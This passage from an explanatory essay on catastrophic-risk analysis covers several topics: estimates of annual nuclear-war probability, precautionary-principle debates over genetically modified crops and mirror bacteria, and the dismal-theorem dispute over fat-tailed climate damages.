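The result is sensitive to assumptions in two of these steps. The 1995 alarm did reach a leader, and counting it in the second step would double the result. The third step's one-in-three chance of a catastrophic decision to launch is based on a single good decision. If that chance were one in 100, the result would be below 0.03% a year. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be weakest here.

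They gave each uncertain input a range instead of a single figure and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The average estimate was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that no leader would ever launch in a calm period, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

About half of the average risk came from crises, although on the model's average inputs a crisis is in progress less than 0.2% of the time. One reason is that leaders are more likely to believe a warning when they already expect an attack. Another is that American operators gave intelligence of a likely attack the same weight as a satellite or radar signal, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, one faulty sensor could therefore be enough to produce such a warning, so the requirement for two signals gives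 less protection when it is most needed.

A false alarm during a conventional war might also turn a deliberate but limited conflict into a nuclear one, so analysts cannot treat escalation and false alarm as mutually exclusive or simply add their probabilities. The false-alarm model's median is close to Hellman's 1%, but this gives little reassurance that either figure is right. Hellman's figure covers every route to nuclear war, while the model covers only false alarms, and the model's estimate of how often crises occur comes partly from him.

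### What experts expect

Another way to estimate the chance of nuclear war is to ask people who study it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, covering 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045.

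The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. Spread evenly over 21 years, these are annual chances of about 0.24%, 0.05% and 0.5%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys and converted their results to annual rates. The table shows some of these rates beside the 2024 results. Senator Richard Lugar's survey covered any nuclear attack, and most of its respondents expected terrorists to carry it out.

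| Survey | Event | Respondents | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 79 experts | 2.2% |
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 11 experts | 0.68% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 110 experts | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 41 superforecasters | 0.05% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 12 experts | 0.12% |
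| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 88 superforecasters | 0.06% |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the surveys asked about different events, and experts gave lower chances to worse outcomes. Superforecasters did the opposite, giving a slightly higher annual chance to a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity than to one that kills ten million people. The surveys used different groups in different years, but the mismatch still suggests that a difference of 0.01 percentage points means little.

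The 2024 survey also asked how particular events would change the risk. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought it would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. For someone who held all these median views, the risk by 2045 would be 11.5% with an invasion and about 2.8% without one, which average to 5% when weighted by the chance of invasion. However, 50 of the 151 respondents gave at least one set of answers that could not all be true.

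A good forecasting record gives these numbers only limited support. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within six months, and skilled forecasters can disagree wildly about very small probabilities. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. Their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

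Forecasters have since tried shorter and more specific questions. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes forecasts about the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran conflicts that were ready within 12 hours and broke each conflict down into the events that might precede escalation. People can score these forecasts because they soon learn whether the events happened.

The US Congress asked the National Academies to examine the whole range of methods. The resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), gives no estimate of its own for the probability of nuclear war and finds too little direct evidence for an empirical one. It calls the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear". Expert judgement is often the only information available, and it reflects the experts' biases. The committee saw more value in using risk analysis to expose assumptions,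 compare classes of scenario and answer narrower questions, such as how often to inspect a nuclear facility.

### One bomb or thousands

"Nuclear war" covers outcomes that differ in scale by a factor of thousands. A country might explode one weapon over a military target, two regional powers might destroy each other's cities, or the United States and Russia might fire a large part of their arsenals. Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for convenience, but grants that a war could stay limited.

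Experts in the 2024 survey thought a deliberate nuclear detonation would make catastrophe more likely but not inevitable. The median expert would multiply the risk by four, raising a 5% estimate to 20%. An accidental detonation would leave the median forecast unchanged, and about 15% of participants would lower theirs because the shock might push governments to reduce the danger.

The worst outcomes can dominate the expected loss even when they are the least likely. The following figures are invented:

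| Outcome | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb on a city | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Regional war | 0.1% | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Full-scale war | 0.02% | 2 billion | 400,000 |

Full-scale war accounts for 89% of the expected deaths but only 3% of the total probability. The estimate of expected deaths therefore depends mainly on the effects that scientists understand least. They can estimate immediate deaths from blast fairly well, but the National Academies list fires, damage to modern cities and nuclear winter among the effects that are poorly known or hard to quantify. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Hellman cites studies indicating that a war between India and Pakistan, with about 300 weapons between them, could kill up to a billion people in this way.

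### When leaders respond to the odds

A government, unlike a mechanical part, may change its behaviour in response to an estimate of how likely war is. Leaders who believe that war is very unlikely may take more chances in a crisis, which would raise the risk. They may also raise it on purpose. A 1995 report by the US command responsible for nuclear forces recommended letting adversaries fear that some American leaders were "out of control", because fear makes deterrence work. An estimate based on past behaviour can therefore go out of date as soon as one side changes its strategy or its opinion of the other.

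Defenders of risk analysis reply, as they did over reactors, that governments can usefully rank safety measures by the share of the risk each would remove, even when the total risk is uncertain. In the 2024 survey, the median expert expected a secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states to cut the risk by 25%, and all six policies examined to halve it if adopted together. In Barrett and colleagues' model, moving both countries' missile submarines away from each other's coasts would give leaders more time to decide and reduce the median risk of inadvertent war from 0.9% a year to 0.3%.

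The total matters when the money could be spent on something else. The median expert thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of establishing the communications network from 15% to 25%. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% and the network would cut it by 25%, the funding would prevent at least 12,500 deaths on average, at a cost of about $40,000 each. With the superforecasters' lower medians, it would prevent about 1,200 deaths, at more than $400,000 each.

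A ranking can also go wrong when a measure reduces one kind of risk but increases another. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published a summary of the false-alarm study, says that analysts must check how such measures affect the risk of intentional war before recommending them. If a country came to expect no submarines near its coast, the other side might be tempted to use them for a surprise attack. If the chance of deliberate attack were 0.3% a year, moving the submarines away would still reduce the total risk under the model's median figures, unless it tripled that chance. But if the model overstates the risk of inadvertent war tenfold, the move would reduce that risk by only 0.06 percentage points, and an increase in the chance of deliberate attack from 0.3% to 0.36% would cancel the benefit.

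## The precautionary principle, from genetically modified crops to mirror bacteria

Governments often have to decide about a new technology before anyone can give even a rough probability that it will cause a disaster, which makes expected value hard to use. The main alternative in law is the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a possible serious harm before science has proved it. Supporters point to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and, once they had it, could do little for the people already exposed. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces the idea to German environmental policy of the 1970s and reports that versions of it appear in at least 14 international documents.

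### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration does not specify what they should do.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version of the principle. They dropped the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. If a company wants to sell a new pesticide and the safety studies are inconclusive, a regulator following the Rio wording may restrict the pesticide but has to consider the cost of doing so. The Wingspread wording requires the company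 to show that the pesticide is safe. Tests cannot prove that a harm will never occur, so the strictness of this version depends on how much proof the regulator demands.

Sunstein describes four versions of the precautionary principle distinguished by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the first, regulators do not let uncertainty stop them from regulating. Under the second, they add a margin of safety to their limits, and under the third, they require the best available technology. Under the fourth, the only one that requires a ban, they prohibit the activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

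Sunstein regards the weak version as a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly step on global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Daniel Steel gives it a larger role, treating it as a limit on which decision rules a government may use.

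### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein rejects the strong version because he thinks it gives no guidance. It requires regulators to act against every possible risk to health or the environment, including the risks of their own regulations, so it forbids both regulating and not regulating. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning, and slow approval of new drugs protects patients from bad drugs but also denies them good ones. When the United States considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would close local water companies and drive people to private wells with more arsenic.

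He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so the harm a new crop might do seems more important than the hunger it might prevent. Many also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference.

Defenders reply that the charge of paralysis assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in cases like asbestos the risks were far from equal. This reply succeeds where only one option could lead to catastrophe. But it requires regulators to compare the risks on each side, and much of the strong version's appeal was that it avoided this comparison.

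Sunstein later proposed narrower principles. The first, from *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006), is that governments should take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability.

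The second principle covers irreversible harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) advises regulators who lack information to buy an "option", which means accepting a loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology is worth +20 if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful, that it has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that nobody could withdraw it after release. Delaying the release would lose 5 in value but reveal whether the technology is harmful.

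- Release it now: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = +8
- Ban it for good: 0
- Wait, then release it only if it is harmless: 0.9 × 20 − 5 = +13

Someone choosing between building and banning would build. Waiting is better than either, provided the delay really does produce the information.

### The least bad worst case

Maximin is one possible rule for choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5. Yet if the better outcome has a 99% chance in both cases, the first option averages 6.99 and the second 14.9.

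The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
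4. The outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The conditions also answer part of Sunstein's objection, since a regulator can't use the rule when every option has an unacceptable worst case. The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because deciding that a threat is realistic seems to require some idea of how likely it is. The philosopher David Resnik says a threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, even if its probability is tiny. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, notes that scholars on all sides agree far-fetched threats do not justify precaution.

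Even people who agree to ignore probabilities may disagree about which choice is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake and scientists who disagree about whether a chemical would save it. The chemical would do some harm to the animals that drink from the lake.

| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
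| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret compares each result with the best achievable in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical is at most 5 worse than the alternative and doing nothing is at most 7 worse, so this rule favours adding it. Hansson considers avoiding the worst outcome the essence of precaution. Supporters of minimax regret like that it gives some weight to benefits people would otherwise miss.

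*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a few different practices match people's intuitions better than his single rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to the worst scenarios without ignoring the others, even when the probabilities are known.

### The proactionary principle

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" that reverses the burden of proof. It is based on the value of the freedom to innovate, and it requires people who want to restrict a technology to justify the restriction, count the benefits it would prevent, and keep it in proportion to the likely harm. More argues that the precautionary principle would have blocked most past discoveries, and that it prevents the experiments by which people learn what is safe.

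Good evidence should override either presumption. When there is hardly any evidence, the decision depends on the presumption, and More's rule allows an untested technology that the Wingspread rule would stop. His argument from learning works well for mistakes that people can survive and correct, but it does not support an experiment whose first failure would leave no one to learn from it.

### The ruin argument against engineered crops

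That distinction is central to *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014). They agree with More that people make progress by tinkering and learning from local failures. They would reserve the precautionary principle for risks of ruin, a total and irreversible loss on a very large scale, such as the end of humanity or of life on Earth.

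A gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot win it back, and the longer he plays, the more likely he is to lose it. If every step carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the annual risk of nuclear war. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of survival is 90% after 1,000 steps, 37% after 10,000 and 0.005% after 100,000. This chance tends to zero as *n* grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They add that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it, however small the probability of ruin.

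Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to only some dangerous technologies. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because its accidents stay local and analysts understand them fairly well. They include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and breed with wild relatives, and because farmers grow the same few varieties over enormous areas. In 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. With traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads. Taleb and colleagues think genetic engineering bypasses this process and so produces fat tails, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls so slowly as outcomes get more extreme that the extremes can dominate the average.

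They say this conclusion doesn't require computing a probability, since the essential question is whether global harm is possible. That turns a question of degree back into an either-or question, and the calculation supports that step less than it seems to.

### Testing the argument

The chance of survival tends to zero only if *p* stays the same or falls slowly enough. Suppose the first step carries a 1% chance of ruin, and better knowledge halves that chance at each later step. The chances of ruin then add up to 2%, so the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%.

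The risk at each step may also depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering has a hidden flaw that makes every new crop dangerous, and a 99% chance that it has none. The chance of survival is then at least 99%, however many crops are introduced. Each harmless crop would also be some evidence that the flaw does not exist.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss also creates a problem. In explaining why thin-tailed risks matter less, Taleb and colleagues say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not very worrying. But if ruin is an infinite loss, both probabilities give an infinite expected loss. They can dismiss such probabilities only by admitting that some chances of ruin are small enough to accept, and then they need to estimate the chance of ruin from genetically modified crops after all. They also treat natural variation as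 practically safe because the Earth has survived so much of it, but, as with nuclear war, only survivors can look back on such a record.

The argument that genetically modified crops could cause global ruin also needs a plausible mechanism. A gene that escapes into wild plants may be impossible to recall, but it would cause ruin only if it damaged ecosystems or harvests across the world faster than people could respond. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger with the nineteenth-century potato famine. Those potatoes were conventionally bred, so the famine is evidence against relying on a single variety, whether engineered or not. A country worried about this could limit the share of its farmland planted with any one variety.

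Refusing the crops also carries risks. Sunstein notes that many people expect a ban to cause numerous deaths, with a small chance of many more, because engineered crops could be cheaper and healthier. Golden rice, for example, contains a precursor of vitamin A, a nutrient many poor people lack. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine a "red herring" and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say hunger comes from bad policy, and estimate that the maize the United States turned into ethanol could have fed two-thirds of a billion people. They suggest ordinary vitamin supplements as an alternative to golden rice.

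Hunger on its own is not ruin. But a new plant disease or a sudden change in climate could also make harvests fail worldwide, and engineered varieties might be part of the quickest response. If doing without them carries its own chance of ruin, *q*, then the probability of survival tends to zero on both paths, and both carry an infinite loss. The only way to choose between them is to compare *p* and *q*.

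### What the 2016 review could rule out

The US National Academies published the most thorough review of the evidence, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, in 2016. Its committee considered more than 900 publications covering about 20 years of use. It found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten few of them, and found no pattern suggesting that the foods caused disease. The committee also found that weeds and insects had evolved resistance, which it considered a major agricultural problem.

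This is good evidence against common harms large enough to appear in health records and field studies. The review is a direct answer to Taleb and colleagues on this point, because they had cited studies suggesting such harms, including one on toxins in mothers' blood. Someone who asked only whether the crops were harmless or ruinous would overlook the resistant weeds.

Farmers have grown these crops on a large scale for about 30 years, but that record can't exclude a rare catastrophe. If the chance of ruin were 1% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of going 30 years without it. With fat tails, the absence of moderate harm is also less reassuring than usual, because most of the danger lies in one enormous event. The committee could also judge only the crops that existed. It recommended assessing each new plant by its characteristics, whatever method had produced it, so that regulators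 can treat a small change to a familiar crop differently from something wholly new.

The Philippine Supreme Court made the strongest legal use of the principle. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe* describes the court's decision as the first anywhere to make precaution the decisive ground for acting against genetically modified crops. The court set that decision aside in 2016 because the dispute had become moot.

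### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but life mostly uses only one. Life builds its proteins from left-handed parts, and its DNA is right-handed. Chemists already make some of the reversed molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would have the reversed form of all these molecules.

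In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). A 299-page technical report accompanied it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger. That adds some weight to the warning, since they were arguing against their own ambitions.

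Immune systems, predators and enzymes recognise molecules largely by their shape. They might therefore fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could infect people, animals and plants and spread where natural bacteria would be kept in check. The scientists recommended that nobody create such organisms without convincing evidence that they would be safe. This recommendation applies the strong version of the precautionary principle to one narrow kind of organism.

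Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away, and Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives the same range. *Mirror Life*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms as they appear will not work here. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's July 2026 strategy, says there would be few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. An early halt is also less disruptive, because no industry or patient yet depends on mirror organisms.

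### Dissent and decisions

The synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and RAND expects that some scientists may reject the warning or believe they can control the risk.

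The danger itself is also uncertain. British scientific advisers cited in kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article in Russian, caution that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. It would have less food too, since it could not use many natural nutrients. The case for danger is a chain of reasoning about an organism that nobody has observed, and it can contain errors just as the safety arguments for colliders could.

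Such doubts may lower the risk without making it negligible. A released mirror bacterium would cause a global disaster only if it found enough food, evaded its natural enemies, infected many kinds of host, and spread faster than people could stop it. Even if each of these conditions had only a one-in-ten chance of being met, given that the earlier ones had been met, the chance of disaster would still be one in 10,000. These figures are invented, and no observations yet support better ones.

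Most of what followed the warning was discussion and advice, none of it binding. Scientists debated where to draw the line at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. In 2026, according to kz24.news, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned that self-replicating mirror cells could be catastrophic, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. RAND wants the United States to seek common restraint with China and to work openly, because secrecy could start the competition RAND hopes to avoid. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who are still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

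### When a flat prohibition is the better rule

The two cases differ most in what people could do after a mistake. A regulator can withdraw a bad crop and farmers can plant different seed, even if some of the crop's genes remain in wild plants, but people may be unable to remove a mirror bacterium once it has spread. Field trials also reveal many of a crop's faults while the damage is small, whereas an equivalent trial of a mirror bacterium would require releasing it, which is what the scientists fear.

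A ban on mirror bacteria would also sacrifice far fewer benefits than a ban on engineered crops. Engineered crops already feed people, whereas most of the expected benefits of mirror biology come from single molecules, such as drugs that last longer in the body. The ban proposed in The Straits Times would leave those molecules legal.

A ban has the higher expected value when the chance of disaster is greater than the benefit given up divided by the loss the disaster would cause. Suppose that a disaster from either engineered crops or mirror bacteria would kill a billion people. If banning engineered crops would cause a million deaths through poorer diets, the ban is justified only if the chance of disaster is above one in 1,000. If banning mirror bacteria would cause 10,000 deaths through slower medical progress, the threshold is one in 100,000. The sceptic's estimate of one in 10,000 is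 ten times that threshold, so the ban on mirror bacteria is justified without assuming infinite losses. The evidence on engineered crops shows no comparable way for them to kill a billion people.

The rule should be flat, rather than leaving a committee to judge each experiment separately, because committees make mistakes. If reviewers considered 1,000 proposals and had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting a disaster through each time, there would be a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The ruin argument works well here because the decisions are alike and each error could be final. Reviewing crops one by one is more reasonable, since regulators can correct most wrong approvals and learn from them.

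According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, eliminating the worst case is a bad rule when doing so would impose high risks and costs, eliminate large benefits, or create uncertain risks of its own. A total ban on engineered crops would, at the least, eliminate large benefits. A ban on mirror bacteria would largely avoid that problem, but it could create uncertain risks if it drove the work into secret laboratories or persuaded a government that a rival was breaking the rules.

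The wording of a ban also matters. A ban on completed, self-replicating mirror cells would be clear and would hinder medicine little, but it would apply only to the last step, which a laboratory might by then be able to take within weeks. An earlier limit would leave more time to detect a violation, but it would forbid some research on useful molecules.

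## How expected value breaks down in extreme climate change and Pascal's mugging

The argument for banning mirror bacteria compared the expected deaths with and without a ban, both of which were finite. Sometimes the expected-value sum has no finite total, or one vague possibility makes it so large that nothing else in the decision matters. Economists encountered this problem when studying extreme climate change, and philosophers encountered it in a thought experiment about an unarmed mugger.

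### A sum that never settles

Suppose a disaster can take any of an endless series of levels. Level *n* has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and does 3ⁿ units of harm, so there is a half chance of 3 units, a quarter chance of 9, an eighth chance of 27, and so on. Each level is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful, so it adds one and a half times as much to the expected harm. The total therefore depends on where the analyst stops counting:

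| Last level counted | Chance of anything worse | Expected harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 170 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 9,973 |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 575,250 |

If level *n* of a catastrophe has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and does 3ⁿ units of harm, with no highest level, the expected harm is infinite because harm grows faster than probability shrinks. An analyst who ignores chances below one in a million gets a finite answer almost 60 times higher than one who ignores chances below one in 1,000. If level *n* did only 1.5ⁿ units of harm, the expected harm would be 3, and the first 10 levels would account for 2.83 of it.

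*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates the problem with a city deciding how far from a fault line people may build. The city could plan for the worst earthquake expected in a century, then repeat the exercise for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. Usually the safe distance soon stops changing much. But if it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, then no distance is best, and the limit the city sets depends entirely on which earthquakes the planners leave out.

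### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be a case of this kind. His 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* begins with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C but could not exclude values well above 4.5°C. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies behind that estimate and inferred a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

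He then added the greenhouse gases that warming itself might release, for example from thawing permafrost. In a simple model, sensitivity is

S = 1.2 ÷ (1 − g)

where *g* measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. One study suggested that the extra gases would add about 0.067 to *g*. If sensitivity is 3°C without them, that raises it only to 3.6°C. But it raises 7°C to 11.5°C, and 10°C to 22.6°C, because *g* is then already close to 1. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over two centuries or so. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and said that nobody could know the real ones.

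The theorem concerns how such ignorance changes a probability distribution. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and people know its spread, the chance of a result more than ten standard deviations on the bad side is about one in 10²³. If they have to estimate the spread from ten observations, they must allow for the possibility that it is larger than their estimate. The chance of a result more than ten estimated standard deviations on the bad side then rises to about one in 1.3 million. The distribution now has a fat tail, which Weitzman defines as one where probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it, since disasters are too rare to provide much data.

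A fat tail matters so much here because of how economists usually measure welfare. In the standard formula, an extra unit of consumption is worth

C^(−η)

where C is the consumption people already have and η measures their aversion to risk. With η at 2, a common choice, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.

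Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. He multiplied the value of that unit in each possible future by the probability of that future and added up the results. In his model, the value rises exponentially as the loss grows, while the probability has a fat tail and falls only as a power of the size of the loss. As in the toy example, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should sacrifice nearly everything it produces to limit warming.

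Weitzman wanted analysts to keep the tail of the distribution even though its probabilities are small and imprecise, because cutting it off amounts to setting those probabilities to exactly zero. He also thought the imprecision was a reason for more concern, because it makes the tail fatter.

### Putting a limit on the loss

The obvious reply is that nothing is infinitely valuable. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that an extra unit of consumption would be worth a great deal to people close to starving, but argues that this value is not infinite. If it has an upper limit, the expected value is finite even when the probability distribution has a fat tail.

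He compared two distributions of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is about one in 22,000 in the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% in the fat-tailed one. He made the deliberately severe assumption that warming of T degrees leaves a fraction 1/(1 + T) of consumption. The next table applies his formulas with η at 2 and holds the value of an extra unit of consumption constant above a chosen temperature. A value of 1 is the unit's worth without warming.

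| Value stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed distribution justifies the greater sacrifice because it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes, with a 22% chance of exceeding 3°C compared with 16% for the fat-tailed one. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2011), the published version of the paper, also stresses that a thin tail can justify spending more than a fat one.

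Weitzman had expected this reply and had himself put a limit on the loss. He based it on how much consumption a society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Estimates for an individual life come to roughly 100 times a person's consumption. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times consumption for each person, and has a 0.5% chance of ending, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. The loss is no longer infinite, but the answer still depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure. People should give up only 33% if civilisation is worth 100 times consumption, and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times.

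### Whether the conditions hold

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) had already argued that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain dangers. Nordhaus's 2010 paper shows how odd one of those conditions is. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, the standard formula implies that the world should spend the money even if the chance of the asteroid's arrival were one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies, however, accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

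Some people say they would not accept a tiny risk of death for a large sum of money. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses an experiment in which people imagined a pile of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and an offer of $220,000 to swallow one. In 1998 about half refused. Someone who weighed only the average gain and loss would refuse only if they valued their life at more than $220 trillion. Strong risk aversion could explain that, but it can't explain why some people said they would refuse however large the pile, because under expected utility, anyone who prefers being alive and richer to being alive and poorer must accept once the chance of death is small enough.

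Blasco and Chichilnisky favour a rule that gives catastrophe a fixed weight however unlikely it is. Applied consistently, the rule could forbid many everyday activities, since a car trip at the one-in-four-million risk mentioned earlier is 250 times as dangerous as the pill. Probability neglect explains people's answers to an imaginary offer more simply than this rule does.

Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, he shows that the sum stays finite unless η exceeds a threshold equal to one plus the exponent describing how quickly large losses become rare. He estimated the exponent from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for declines generally, which puts the threshold at 5.2, far above the usual η of 2. For declines of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, with a standard error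 of 0.75. Two standard errors below that estimate, the threshold falls to about 1.9, so by his own test the data on the worst declines cannot rule out an infinite sum. The data also come from single countries, which could trade with a world that had not collapsed.

Nordhaus's case against Weitzman's temperatures is stronger. Averaging the upper limits of separate studies overstates the uncertainty, because independent studies together give a more precise estimate than any one of them. In his example, which combines a study of 10 observations with one of 10,000, averaging the limits gives a result more than ten times too high. He also used temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to argue that climate sensitivity is unlikely to exceed 12°C. In 2021 the IPCC gave 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range, which makes Weitzman's 1% chance of 20°C look much too high.

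Weitzman argues that a limit on temperature doesn't resolve the problem, because nobody knows how much damage 10°C would do. Most models at the time used a formula fitted to 2°C or 3°C and extended it to higher temperatures. The estimated loss at 10°C was only 19% of output in one well-known model, but it is 91% under the formula in Pindyck's example.

The timing of climate damage also matters. According to the abstract of a paper co-written by the climate scientist Gerard Roe and posted on Stand-Up Economist, the ocean warms very slowly and high climate sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect. Analyses that ignore this may place the worst damage too early, when people have had less time to grow richer or adapt. Weitzman acknowledges the delay but replies that it also means the harm may be locked in long before anyone can observe it.

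### What remains of the theorem

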